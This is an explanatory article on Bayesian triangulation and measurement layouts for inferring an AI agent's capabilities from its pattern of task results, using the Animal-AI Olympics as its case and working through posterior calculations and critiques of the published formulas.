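# Inferring an AI system's capabilities from its pattern of task results by Bayesian triangulation

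## Why a single score does not show what a system can do

Bayesian triangulation is a method for estimating what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do from its pattern of successes and failures. An evaluator gives the system many tasks that require different mixtures of skills, then compares the results to estimate the probability that the system has each skill, or has it to a given degree. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method and tests it on agents that search for rewards in a simulated 3D world. Mechanics have long used similar reasoning. When a car will not start, a mechanic tries the headlights because they need the battery but not the starter motor.

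Burden and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which an agent must reach a reward hidden behind one of three walls in an arena. The agent needs object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. It also has to remember which wall hides the reward while it moves, and to get there over ramps and around the wall. An agent that fails may lack object permanence, but it may equally well have forgotten the location or failed to get over the ramp, and the evaluator records the same zero in each case.

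The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the result. An agent that navigates well but has no object permanence should do fine in an arena where everything stays visible, but an agent that cannot climb ramps will still fail there if the arena has ramps. Neither a developer who wants to repair the agent nor one who wants to deploy it can tell from a score of zero which ability it lacks.

### Performance and capability

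A system's performance is whether it passed or failed a particular *task instance*, meaning one concrete problem with one result. A *capability* is a kind of thing the system can do, such as navigate or remember. Evaluators observe performance and have to infer capability from it.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, defined a cognitive ability (his term for a capability) as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. On his account, the ability is necessary for those tasks but may not be sufficient. For example, driving a car requires spatial ability, but spatial ability alone is not enough. If chance and shortcuts played no part, a success would therefore be evidence for every capability the task needs, whereas a failure would show only that something was missing.

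Chance and shortcuts can affect whether an agent succeeds at a task. Burden and colleagues imagine a reward that rolls leftwards behind a screen. An agent with no object permanence might still find it because earlier training rewarded going forward some number of steps and then turning left. An agent that does have object permanence might take such a roundabout route that it runs out of time. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that several explanations fit the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not show which one is correct.

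Hernández-Orallo describes a rather extreme case in which a system lacked the capability that people would normally infer from its performance. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe published a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that took twelve IQ tests and averaged about 96, close to the human average. The program contained separate routines for kinds of question that its programmers had seen beforehand. Its scores ranged from 59 on one test to 112.5 on another, and Sanghi and Dowe insisted that it was not intelligent.

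To connect results with capabilities, an evaluator has to describe each task instance's *demands*, meaning how much of each capability it requires. An instance with five objects to remember demands a memory capability of at least five objects, and one with a reward 20 metres away demands navigation over 20 metres. Capability and demand share a scale, so an evaluator can compare them directly. Unlike a percentage score, a statement such as "this agent manages distances up to about 20 metres" also applies to arenas that were not in the test.

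### What averages and category scores leave out

Most AI evaluations end in an average. Hernández-Orallo writes it as a weighted sum, which in slightly simplified notation is

average score = Σ p(i) × r(i),

where r(i) is the system's expected result on instance i and p(i) is the weight that the test gives to that instance. The weights come from whoever assembled the test. Change them and the score changes, although the system is exactly what it was before.

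The 2022 conference paper *Not a Number*, by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, illustrates this with an agent that reaches a reward in 50 of 100 trials. If the evaluator adds 1,000 easy trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and the agent passes them all, its success rate rises from 50% to about 95%, although its ability to navigate has not improved.

The same paper compares two self-driving cars with similar success rates. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes with most weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. A cautious operator could use the first car on clear days, but would have no obvious way to choose days when the second could be trusted. The success rates don't show this difference.

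*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown found that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The same classifier would have scored much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces. The article also notes that a plain average treats every task as equally important, so in BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, understanding sports counts as much as causal reasoning.

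The usual remedy is to break the average into categories, such as "memory" or "object permanence", and report a score for each. This helps somewhat, but Burnell and colleagues observe that each category score is still an average and still depends on which instances are in the category. Categories also work poorly for demands that come in degrees. A 60% navigation score could describe an agent that succeeds at every short distance and fails at every long one, or an agent that fails 40% of the time at any distance.

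The hidden-reward task has a worse problem. It is classified as a test of "object permanence", but it also requires memory and navigation, as nearly any such test for a moving agent must. An agent that cannot steer will score close to zero whatever it understands about hidden objects. To tell whether a low score comes from poor navigation, poor memory or a lack of object permanence, the evaluator needs to record everything each instance demands and compare instances whose demands differ. Here, *triangulation* refers to this comparison.

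### One failure and two passes

A small calculation shows how much we can learn from the comparison. For simplicity, we treat each capability as either present or absent. Before any testing, we assume that navigation, memory and object permanence are independent and each present with probability 1/2. This gives eight possible cases, from a system with all three capabilities to one with none, each with probability 1/8. These starting probabilities are the *prior*.

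The calculation also needs an assumption about how capabilities affect results. We assume the system passes a task with probability 0.9 if it has every capability the task needs, and 0.1 otherwise, to allow for slips and lucky passes.

Now the system fails the hidden-reward task, which needs all three capabilities. The *likelihood* of a case is the probability of the observed result if that case were true. Here it is 0.1 for a system with all three capabilities and 0.9 for each of the other seven cases. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1, which gives the *posterior* for each case. The products are 0.0125 for the complete system and 0.1125 for each of the other cases, and the eight products add up to 0.8. The complete system therefore has a posterior of about 0.016, and every other case has one of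 about 0.141.

Object permanence is absent in four of the eight cases, each of which now has a probability of 0.141, so the probability that the system lacks object permanence has risen from 0.50 to 0.56. The same is true for memory and for navigation. The failure has nearly ruled out a system with all three capabilities, but the seven cases in which at least one is missing are still equally likely.

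Repeating the task hardly helps. Even an endless run of failures could at most eliminate the complete system, leaving seven equally probable cases, four of which lack object permanence. The probability that the system lacks object permanence would therefore never exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. Learning more would require tasks with different demands.

The evaluator therefore gives the system a simpler task, navigating to a reward in plain sight, and the system passes. The probability that it lacks navigation drops to 0.125, while the probabilities that it lacks memory and that it lacks object permanence each rise to 0.625. The results don't yet distinguish between those two. The system then passes a task that needs both navigation and memory but involves no hidden object. The table gives the full calculation. The likelihood for each case is the product of the probabilities of the three results,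 which assumes that the results are independent given the system's capabilities.

| Navigation | Memory | Object permanence | Prior | Posterior after the failure alone | Likelihood of all three results | Posterior after all three results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.080 |
| present | present | absent | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.723 |
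| present | absent | present | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.080 |
| present | absent | absent | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.080 |
| absent | present | present | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.009 |
| absent | present | absent | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.009 |
| absent | absent | present | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.009 |
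| absent | absent | absent | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.009 |

The rows in which object permanence is absent add up to a probability of 0.82. The probability that memory is absent has fallen to 0.18, and the probability that navigation is absent has fallen to 0.04. Most of the probability is now on a single case, a system that can navigate and remember but does not understand that hidden things persist. There is still an 8% chance that the system has all three capabilities and made a mistake on the hidden-reward task.

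The system passed two tasks out of three. Suppose a second system also passes two, the hidden-reward task and the navigation task, but fails the one that needs navigation and memory. Under the same assumptions, the probability that this second system lacks object permanence is 0.375, less than half the figure for the first. Both systems average 67%, so the average does not show this difference.

Category scores can mislead in a different way. Suppose a third system fails all three tasks, which the evaluator has filed under "navigation", "memory" and "object permanence". These results are strong evidence only that the system lacks navigation, though a reader who saw 0% in each category would naturally conclude that it lacks all three abilities. The probability that it lacks navigation rises to 0.94, because every task required it. The probability that it lacks memory is 0.52, and the probability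 that it lacks object permanence stays at 0.50, because a system that cannot navigate would fail the tasks whether or not it understood hidden objects.

All these figures depend on the assumed prior and the assumed pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1. If the hidden-reward task also made a demand that the evaluator had overlooked, the calculation would count a failure caused by that demand as evidence that the system lacks object permanence. The calculation also treats capabilities as either present or absent, although real capabilities come in degrees.

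### Where the idea comes from

Researchers who study animals and infants have long faced this problem. They cannot ask their subjects what they understood, and they often have only a few subjects, so they rely heavily on the design of their tasks. Burden and colleagues draw on this tradition, where researchers commonly infer a single individual's capabilities by contrasting the demands of different tasks. In one test for primates, the experimenter hides a reward under one of three identical cups and lets the animal lift only one. A wrong choice ends the trial, so the animal cannot find the reward by trial and error.

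A wrong choice, however, could still come from poor memory or simple confusion. Control tasks help check for this by removing the demand of interest while keeping the rest of the situation the same. The version of the cup test for AI agents has 359 instances that require object permanence and 239 that do not, because the reward stays visible throughout. Failing the first kind but passing the second suggests that the system lacks object permanence, while failing both suggests a more basic problem. In the worked example, the tasks that the system passes also serve as controls.

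The word "triangulation" is also used in the social sciences, where it means applying several methods to the same question. Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, trace it to the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. In the 1890s Du Bois estimated the incomes of Black households in Philadelphia. He had four methods, including asking the family and looking at the home, but fully trusted none of them. He based each estimate on at least three of the four, which Heesen and colleagues interpret as a kind of vote. They use a model from voting theory to show why this can be sensible. For example, three methods might each pick the right answer out of four with probability 1/3 and each wrong answer with probability 2/9. Someone who adopts any answer that two or more methods share, and otherwise guesses among the answers given, is right with probability 29/81, or about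 0.36, which is slightly better than any single method.

Burden and colleagues cite this work as support for triangulation as a form of inference, but the two kinds of triangulation are less alike than the shared name suggests. Heesen and colleagues deliberately avoid specifically Bayesian assumptions, and their methods all address one question, so disagreement between the methods is a problem. Trpin objects in *Against methodological gambling* that guessing when methods disagree is a gamble, and that a modest investigator should withhold judgement. When an evaluator compares tasks with different demands, a pass on one and a failure on another do not contradict each other, and the difference between the results is evidence about the system's capabilities. The voting result is therefore at best indirect support for inferring capabilities from tasks, which has to be justified by Bayes' rule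 and an accurate account of what each task demands.

The case for measuring capabilities in AI grew out of criticism of how the field evaluated its systems. In *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) distinguished task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does the job it was built for, from ability-oriented evaluation, which characterises a system by its cognitive abilities. He thought task-oriented evaluation was right for specialised systems such as chess programs. But an assistant or a household robot has to deal with tasks that nobody listed in advance, and its score on past tasks is a poor guide to how well it will do them. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, relies on the same distinction and adds that knowing a system's abilities is relevant to predicting how it will behave when things go wrong.

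Hernández-Orallo acknowledged that ability-oriented evaluation was at a very early stage, and that somebody has to decide what the abilities are and then find exercises that represent them. Psychology offered ready-made tests, but researchers had studied the link between test questions and abilities only in humans. The same question might measure something else in a machine, as the small program that passed IQ tests suggests.

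*Not a Number* analyses results by the features of each task instance. Burnell and colleagues used data from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019 in which AI agents attempted tasks inspired by research on animal cognition. They selected 68 agents and 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the agent has to fetch a reward in an open arena. For each task they recorded features that should affect difficulty (the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of or behind the agent) and features that should not, such as the reward's colour. Then they drew a grid for each agent, with distance on one axis and size on the other, and filled each cell with the agent's success rate for that combination.

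Two agents with similar overall success rates produced very different grids. One, called Juohmaru, did well when rewards were large and close, and worse as they became smaller or more distant. The other, Sparklemotion, was unpredictable across nearly the whole grid. Burnell and colleagues also proposed a more robust summary score that averages the cells instead of the trials. A thousand extra easy trials would then fall in one cell and barely change the score, provided the test covers the grid well enough.

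One limitation of the grids is that two features may vary together. In the competition data, distant rewards tended to lie behind the agent, with a correlation of 0.66 between the two features. When an agent fails on such an instance, the reward may have been too far away, or the agent may never have turned round. A test designer can prevent this ambiguity by varying the two features independently, but an analyst using an existing test has to accept more uncertainty about the cause. For harder tests, Burnell and colleagues recommend that if an agent is known to navigate poorly, tests of its object permanence should stay within the distances it can manage, since otherwise it will fail them all whether or not it has object permanence.

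None of this is possible without results for individual instances, which AI researchers rarely publish. The 2023 *Science* article cites an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. In the article, Burnell and colleagues called for breakdowns by relevant features, benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and public access to each system's result on each instance, along with the instance's annotations. They acknowledged that annotation takes labour and that dividing data finely makes it easier to mistake chance results for patterns.

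A grid also becomes hard to read with more than two or three features, and it does not show how probable different explanations of a failure are relative to each other. Burden and colleagues therefore replaced the grid with a *measurement layout*, a network of formulas that connects a system's capabilities and the demands of each task instance to the probability of success.

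## How a model links capabilities and task demands to success

A measurement layout is drawn as a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. Some boxes hold facts about the task instance, such as the distance to the reward, and others hold properties of the system, such as how far it can navigate. Arrows lead from both kinds of box to a box for the result, usually through other boxes. Each box with an incoming arrow has a formula, called a *linking function*, that calculates its value from the boxes that point to it.

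The table lists the parts that Burden and colleagues use, with examples from their layout for the Animal-AI Olympics.

| Part of the layout | Example | Source of the value | Differs between instances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task feature | distance to the reward | the evaluator's records | yes |
| Capability | navigation | estimate from the results | no |
| Bias | a pull to the left or right | estimate from the results | no |
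| Noise level | how far results ignore the task's demands | estimate from the results | no |
| Intermediate performance | chance of getting to the reward | calculation | yes |
| Result | pass or fail | observation | yes |

The capabilities, biases and noise level together make up the system's *capability profile*. An evaluator writes the layout once for a set of tasks, then estimates each system's profile separately, without using other systems' results. The formulas use a profile and the features of a new instance to calculate a probability of success. The evaluator uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from results to a profile.

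The record shows only whether the agent passed, not its intermediate performances. The layout still has separate boxes for seeing the reward and reaching it, because size should affect whether the agent sees the reward and distance should affect whether it gets there. The evaluator has to supply that knowledge, choose the features and decide how the parts combine. Burden and colleagues consider the need for detailed domain knowledge and well-built tests the biggest challenge in constructing a layout.

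### From a margin to a probability

The simplest linking function compares one capability with one demand. It subtracts the demand from the capability and puts the difference, or *margin*, through the logistic function σ:

probability of success = σ(capability − demand), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Margins of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and margins of -1, -2 and -3 give 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05.

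A capability is measured in the same unit as the demand it has to meet, so that one can be subtracted from the other. If the evaluator records distance in metres, navigation capability is also in metres. Where there is nothing physical to measure, the unit might be a level on a rubric. In an example from Burden and colleagues, an agent with a navigation capability of 20 metres does very well when the reward is much closer than that, succeeds about half the time at around 20 metres, and fails when the reward is much further away.

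A capability is therefore the level of demand at which the system has a 50% chance of success, provided that nothing else about the task makes it harder. If the reward 20 metres away is also hard to see, the agent will succeed less than half the time. The formula sets the threshold at 50%, which may be too low for some purposes. An operator who needs 95% reliability from this agent should keep rewards within about 17 metres, because a margin of 3 gives a 0.95 probability of success.

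Psychologists use the same subtraction to score exams and intelligence tests. Junker and Sijtsma (2001) write the Rasch model, a standard model of test answers, as

logit P = θ − β,

where P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the person's ability and β is the difficulty of the question. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)), and it reverses the logistic function, so the equation is equivalent to P = σ(θ − β). The two approaches get the difficulty from different places. In the Rasch model β is an unknown number that researchers estimate from many people's answers. In a layout the demand comes from features of the task, such as a measured distance, which is why one system's results can be enough. The linear logistic test model, which Junker and Sijtsma also describe, comes closer to a layout because it breaks β down into a sum of separate parts.

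Two assumptions that Junker and Sijtsma list for such models also apply to layouts. Monotonicity means that more ability never lowers the chance of success. Local independence means that, once the abilities are fixed, the result on one question does not change the probability of success on another. Local independence allowed us to multiply the probabilities of the three results in the worked example with three capabilities. An agent that learned during the test would violate this assumption, since an early success could make later ones more likely.

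The plain formula σ(capability − demand) also contains a less obvious assumption about units, because the choice of unit determines how sharply the predicted probability of success falls with distance. If the agent has a capability of 20 metres and the reward is 19 metres away, the margin is 1 and the probability is 0.73. In centimetres the margin is 100, and success is practically certain. In kilometres the margin is 0.001, and the probability is 0.50. Even with the reward at the agent's feet, the probability in kilometres would be only σ(0.02), or about 0.505.

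The usual remedy is to multiply the margin by a slope k, giving σ(k × (capability − demand)). With a large k, the chance of success drops sharply as demand passes capability, and with a small k it declines gradually. The evaluator can fix k in advance or estimate it. The 2023 version of Burden and colleagues' paper shows no slope in either of its layouts, so one unit of margin has the same effect whether it measures distance, size or seconds.

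### When a task makes several demands

To fetch a reward, an agent has to see it and reach it. Since both capabilities are needed, the natural rule is to multiply the two performances. This rule is *non-compensatory*, meaning that excellent eyesight cannot make up for an inability to move.

Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each demand sharply lowers the predicted success rate when there are many demands. Four demands, each met with probability 0.5, give 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. An agent that meets each of seven demands with probability 0.95 succeeds only 70% of the time. The product is correct if the agent's lapses on different demands are independent. If the lapses tend to occur on the same attempts, perhaps because the agent sometimes freezes, an agent that meets each of four demands half the time could pass up to half the instances.

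In other tasks one capability can stand in for another. A person might answer a question by remembering the answer or by working it out. For such *compensatory* cases the evaluator can add the capabilities before comparing them with the demand:

probability of success = σ(capability A + capability B − demand).

If a model adds capabilities together, a system with capabilities of 2 and 2 has a 0.5 probability of success on a task with a demand of 4, and so does a system with capabilities of 4 and 0. If the model instead multiplies the probabilities of meeting a demand of 2 on each capability, the first system has a 0.25 probability of success and the second about 0.10. Adding capabilities also requires a common scale. An evaluator can't add metres of navigation to seconds of memory without deciding how many metres are worth one second.

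Between these extremes lies the generalised mean. For performances x1 to xn it is

M = ((x1^r + … + xn^r) / n)^(1/r).

The lower the exponent r, the more the weakest performance counts. At r = 1 the result is the ordinary average, so strong performances can fully make up for weak ones. When r is very negative, the result is close to the minimum. The table compares the rules for two agents, one mediocre at four things and the other good at three and poor at the fourth.

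| Rule | All four at 0.5 | Three at 0.95, one at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Minimum (r very negative) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Generalised mean, r = −1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Generalised mean, r close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Average (r = 1) | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Burden and colleagues also use generalised means for a technical reason. They estimate profiles with the software library PyMC, which needs formulas that change smoothly. A strict minimum or maximum has a kink where one input overtakes another, so they replace it with a generalised mean, which approximates it without the kink.

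The choice of rule changes the capabilities that an evaluator infers from the same results. Suppose an agent with four equal capabilities passes 6% of a set of instances that each make four equal demands. If the rule multiplies the four performances, each must be about 0.5, so each capability equals the demand. If the rule averages them, each must be 0.06, so each capability is 2.7 below the demand. That difference would be about half of the distance scale in the Animal-AI Olympics layout, which runs from 0 to 5.3.

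The pass rate on such instances cannot show which rule is right. That requires instances in which one demand rises while the other three stay very easy. Under a product, the probability of success then falls towards zero. Under an average of the four terms, it never falls below about 0.75, because the three easy demands still contribute their full share.

### The layout for the Animal-AI Olympics

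The Animal-AI Olympics gave Burden and colleagues a fairly simple case to begin with. According to Crosby, Beyret, Shanahan and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, the tasks fall into 12 categories, and some of the harder ones require an agent to work out which object it can use to get at food that is out of reach. Burden and colleagues used 69 instances that an agent can solve by simply heading for the reward, and recorded four features of each:

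- the straight-line distance from the agent's starting position to the reward, from 0 to 5.3
- the size demand, from 0 for the largest reward to 1.9 for the smallest
- whether the reward starts in front of the agent (0), to one side (0.5) or behind it (1)
- whether the reward is to the left (−1), centred (0) or to the right (1).

The profile has four numbers, which are navigation, vision, a left-right bias and a noise level. In the 2023 version of the paper, the formulas, with some names shortened here, are:

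side effect = bias × side

navigation performance = σ(navigation − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + side effect)

visual performance = σ(vision − size demand)

probability of success = (1 − noise) × navigation performance × visual performance + noise × (1 − average success rate).

The result of each instance is then a weighted coin toss with that probability of a pass.

In the navigation formula, a reward behind the agent counts as one and a half times as far away, and a reward to one side as one and a quarter times. Burden and colleagues chose the factor of ½ rather than estimating it from the results. This is a substantial assumption, but the data would have been a poor basis for an estimate because distant rewards tended to lie behind the agent.

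More of a capability such as navigation never hurts performance, but a bias to the right helps with rewards on the right and hurts equally with rewards on the left. For example, an agent called Thursday has an estimated navigation of 0.71 and a bias of 1.14. For a reward at distance 1 in front and to the right, its navigation performance is σ(0.71 − 1 + 1.14), or 0.70. If the same reward is to the left, it is 0.19. A model without the bias would have to attribute the failures on the left to poor navigation or noise.

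The model multiplies vision and navigation performance because the agent has to find the reward and then get there. The last formula mixes this product with a constant, in proportions that depend on the noise level. At a noise level of 0, the probability of success equals the product. At 1, it equals the constant for every instance, which Burden and colleagues set to one minus the agent's average success rate.

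That constant is a surprising choice. The agent's average pass rate seems more natural, since an agent that ignored the task's demands would pass at that rate. The two values are close for agents that pass about half the time. But for an agent that passes 90% of instances, the constant is 0.1, so noise almost always lowers its predicted success.

It also makes noise levels difficult to compare between agents. Two simulated agents that Burden and colleagues created for their other layout, which handles noise in the same way, show this. One passes half of all instances whatever they demand, and its estimated noise level is 0.98. The other fails about 90% of instances, again whatever they demand, and its estimated noise level is only 0.11. The low figure follows from the constant, since 0.11 × 0.9 is about 0.10, the agent's success rate. Anyone who read the noise level as a measure of unpredictability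 would wrongly conclude that task demands largely determine this agent's results.

### A worked example with one agent

Juohmaru, the agent that did well with large, close rewards and worse with small or distant ones, passed 54% of the instances. The mean estimates for it are 2.50 for navigation, 0.92 for vision and 0.26 for noise. Its bias makes no difference when the reward is centred.

Take a centred reward in front of the agent at distance 2, with a size demand of 0.5. The navigation margin is 2.50 − 2, or 0.50, which gives a navigation performance of 0.62. The visual margin is 0.92 − 0.5, or 0.42, which gives a visual performance of 0.60. Their product is 0.376. The noise term then adds 0.26 × (1 − 0.54), or 0.12:

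probability of success = 0.74 × 0.376 + 0.12 ≈ 0.40.

The table repeats the calculation for other centred rewards.

| Reward | Distance after the penalty for turning | Navigation performance | Visual performance | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front, distance 0, size demand 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| In front, distance 2, size demand 0.5 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Behind, distance 2, size demand 0.5 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
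| In front, distance 5, size demand 0.5 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Behind, distance 5, size demand 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

At distance 2, Juohmaru's capabilities exceed both demands, but its predicted success is still below one half because the model multiplies two performances that are each only a little above 0.5. For the distant reward behind the agent, navigation has practically no chance of succeeding, and almost all of the predicted success of 0.12 comes from the noise term. Moving the reward further away would barely lower the prediction.

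These numbers use only the mean of each estimate, and the estimates are quite uncertain (navigation is 2.50 ± 1.08). A proper prediction would average the formula over all the plausible profiles and give somewhat different numbers. Even so, 0.61 for the easiest possible reward looks low for an agent that passed 54% of all the instances, many of them much harder.

### The layout for object permanence

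The second layout covers tasks in which the reward may disappear from view and ramps, platforms and lava may lie in the way. It keeps the left-right bias and the noise term but has seven capabilities instead of two: object permanence, memory, vision, navigation on flat ground, and the ability to deal with each of the three obstacles.

A ramp is either there or not, so it has no scale like distance. Burden and colleagues therefore define ramp ability as a probability, and the formula for it in the 2023 version is

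ramp performance = 1 − (1 − ramp ability) × ramp present,

where "ramp present" is 1 or 0. Without a ramp, the performance is 1 and the ability makes no difference. With one, the performance equals the ability. Platforms and lava have the same formula. Navigation performance is the product of these three and of performance on flat ground, which again uses σ(capability − distance) with the left-right effect added. Distance in this layout is Manhattan distance, measured along two perpendicular directions like a walk through city blocks.

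Memory has seconds as its unit, because its demand is the time for which the reward stays out of sight:

memory performance = σ(memory − time out of sight).

Object permanence is harder to put on a scale. Cognitive scientists usually discuss it as something an animal or infant either has or lacks. Burden and colleagues make it a matter of degree by multiplying the time the reward is out of sight by the number of places it could be, which gives a unit of seconds times positions. They then multiply by memory performance, since an agent that forgets the reward cannot look for it in the right place.

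The 2023 paper gives this formula in three inconsistent forms. The main text calculates the demand by multiplying the actual time out of sight by the number of positions. The appendix always multiplies the number of positions by 4 seconds, the longest time in the tests. If a reward disappears for one second among three hiding places, the demand is 3 under the main text's rule and 12 under the appendix's.

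The version in the appendix's table of formulas also has unbalanced brackets. If an occluder (something that hides the reward) is present, that formula appears to reduce to σ(48.4 − object permanence + 4 × positions), so an agent with more object permanence would do worse. The appendix's description in words, however, leads to a sensible formula:

object permanence performance = memory performance × σ(object permanence − 4 × positions), when an occluder is present.

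When there is no occluder, the σ term is practically 1. According to the main text, overall performance is then 1. But the formula in the appendix still multiplies by memory performance, so an agent with a memory of 3 seconds would get σ(3), or about 0.95, even though the reward stays visible.

Vision works as before, with a size demand equal to 5 minus the size of the reward. The probability of success is the product of object permanence, navigation and visual performance, mixed with noise by the same formula as before.

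Consider an agent with an object permanence of 20, a memory of 3 seconds and a ramp ability of 0.5, whose vision and flat navigation are nearly perfect. The reward disappears for 2 seconds into one of three hiding places at the top of a ramp. The object permanence margin is 20 − 12, or 8, which gives a probability of practically 1. Memory gives σ(1), or 0.73, and the ramp gives 0.5. Multiplying these gives a predicted success of about 0.37, even though the agent has no difficulty with object permanence. Cutting the time out of sight to zero but keeping the ramp raises the prediction to about 0.48, while removing the ramp but keeping the 2 seconds raises it to 0.73. An evaluator can use such comparisons to tell the memory weakness from the ramp weakness.

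### Where the printed formulas fall short

The formulas printed in 2023 for the Animal-AI Olympics cannot account for the results of the best agents, several of which, including the winner, Trrrrr, passed 99% of the instances. The formulas limit vision to 1.9, the same as the largest size demand. Even for the largest reward, which has a size demand of 0, visual performance therefore cannot exceed σ(1.9), or 0.87. Noise cannot raise a strong agent above that figure, because the constant in the noise term is close to zero for an agent that nearly always succeeds.

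Chance is not a plausible explanation. Even if all 69 instances had been as easy as the scale allows, an agent with the highest possible capabilities would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing 68 or more, and the actual instances were harder. For a reward in the middle of both scales and in front of the agent, the estimates for ironbar, another of the 99% agents, give a success probability of about 0.63.

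The difficulty is greater at the top of each scale. An agent with the maximum vision has a margin of 0 for the smallest reward, which gives it a visual performance of 0.5. The navigation scale stops at 5.3, but a reward at distance 5.3 behind the agent has a demand of 7.95 after the penalty for turning. Even an agent with the maximum navigation ability would reach it only 7% of the time.

Part of the cause is that the logistic formula has no slope parameter. Size demands span only 1.9 units, and the curve changes too little over that range to describe an agent that always sees rewards above a certain size and never sees smaller ones. For Juohmaru, visual performance falls only from 0.72 for the largest reward to 0.27 for the smallest.

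A slope alone would not remove the problem, because a margin of 0 gives a success probability of 0.5 at any slope. The capability scale also has to extend beyond the hardest demand. With a slope of 5 and a vision scale that ran to 2.9, an agent at the top of the scale would see even the smallest reward with probability 0.99.

The object-permanence layout leaves some room above the hardest demands, but unevenly. Its printed limit for object permanence is 48.4, 10% above the largest demand of 44, and this margin of 4.4 gives a probability of success of 0.99. The limit for memory, 4.4 seconds, is also 10% above the largest demand, but the margin is only 0.4 and the probability is 0.60. When the formula has no slope, the same percentage of headroom has very different effects on scales with different units.

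For this layout at least, the printed table cannot exactly match the model that Burden and colleagues ran. Their estimates for several simulated agents include a memory of 4.8 and an object permanence of 50, both above the table's limits. The table also gives flat navigation a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which would make their estimates of 56 essentially impossible.

The Animal-AI Olympics estimates show no such contradiction. The 99% agents have vision estimates of about 1.85, just under the limit of 1.9, as expected if repeated successes had pushed the estimates towards that limit. Burden and colleagues also report that the layout predicted new results better than a plain average did for agents with success rates between 0.2 and 0.7. They attribute this to the greater variation in those agents' results, but for the strongest agents the low limit may also have contributed.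 We can therefore infer little from a vision estimate of 1.85 about how well one of these agents can see, except that it coped with almost every reward in the test.

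## Working back from results to a capability profile

An evaluator infers a capability profile from results by applying Bayes' rule as in the hidden-reward example, except that each capability has many possible levels.

Suppose only navigation matters and its level is a whole number from 0 to 5. The evaluator begins with a prior of 1/6 on each level. The agent reaches rewards at distances 1 and 2 but fails to reach one at distance 4. For each level, σ(level − distance) gives the probability of each pass, and 1 minus that value gives the probability of the failure. The likelihood is the product of these three probabilities. As before, the posterior is prior times likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all six levels.

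| Navigation level | Prior | Pass at distance 1 | Pass at distance 2 | Failure at distance 4 | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

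The posterior probabilities in the last column give a mean level of 3.15 and a standard deviation of 1.24. Before the test, the mean was 2.5 and the standard deviation 1.71, so the three results have narrowed the range of plausible levels only a little. If the agent repeated the same three results ten times over, the mean would be 3.22 and the standard deviation about 0.46.

### Why the computer has to sample

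The total is easy to add up with one capability and six levels. The layout for the Animal-AI Olympics has four unknown numbers in each profile, and 100 levels for each of them would make 100 million combinations. The object-permanence layout has nine unknowns, which would make 10^18 combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 32 years for a single agent. Capabilities also vary continuously, so the exact total is an integral, and for most layouts nobody can solve it on paper.

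Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing the total. In the simplest kind, the computer starts from an arbitrary profile, proposes a random change to it, and multiplies prior by likelihood for both the old profile and the new one. If the new profile has the higher product, the computer moves to it. If the new product is lower, the computer moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stays where it is. In the table, a move from level 3 to level 4 would go ahead about 90% of the time, and a move from level 3 to level 1 about 27% of the time. Dividing both products by the total would not change their ratio, so the computer doesn't need the total. After many steps, the share of time spent at each level approaches that level's posterior probability.

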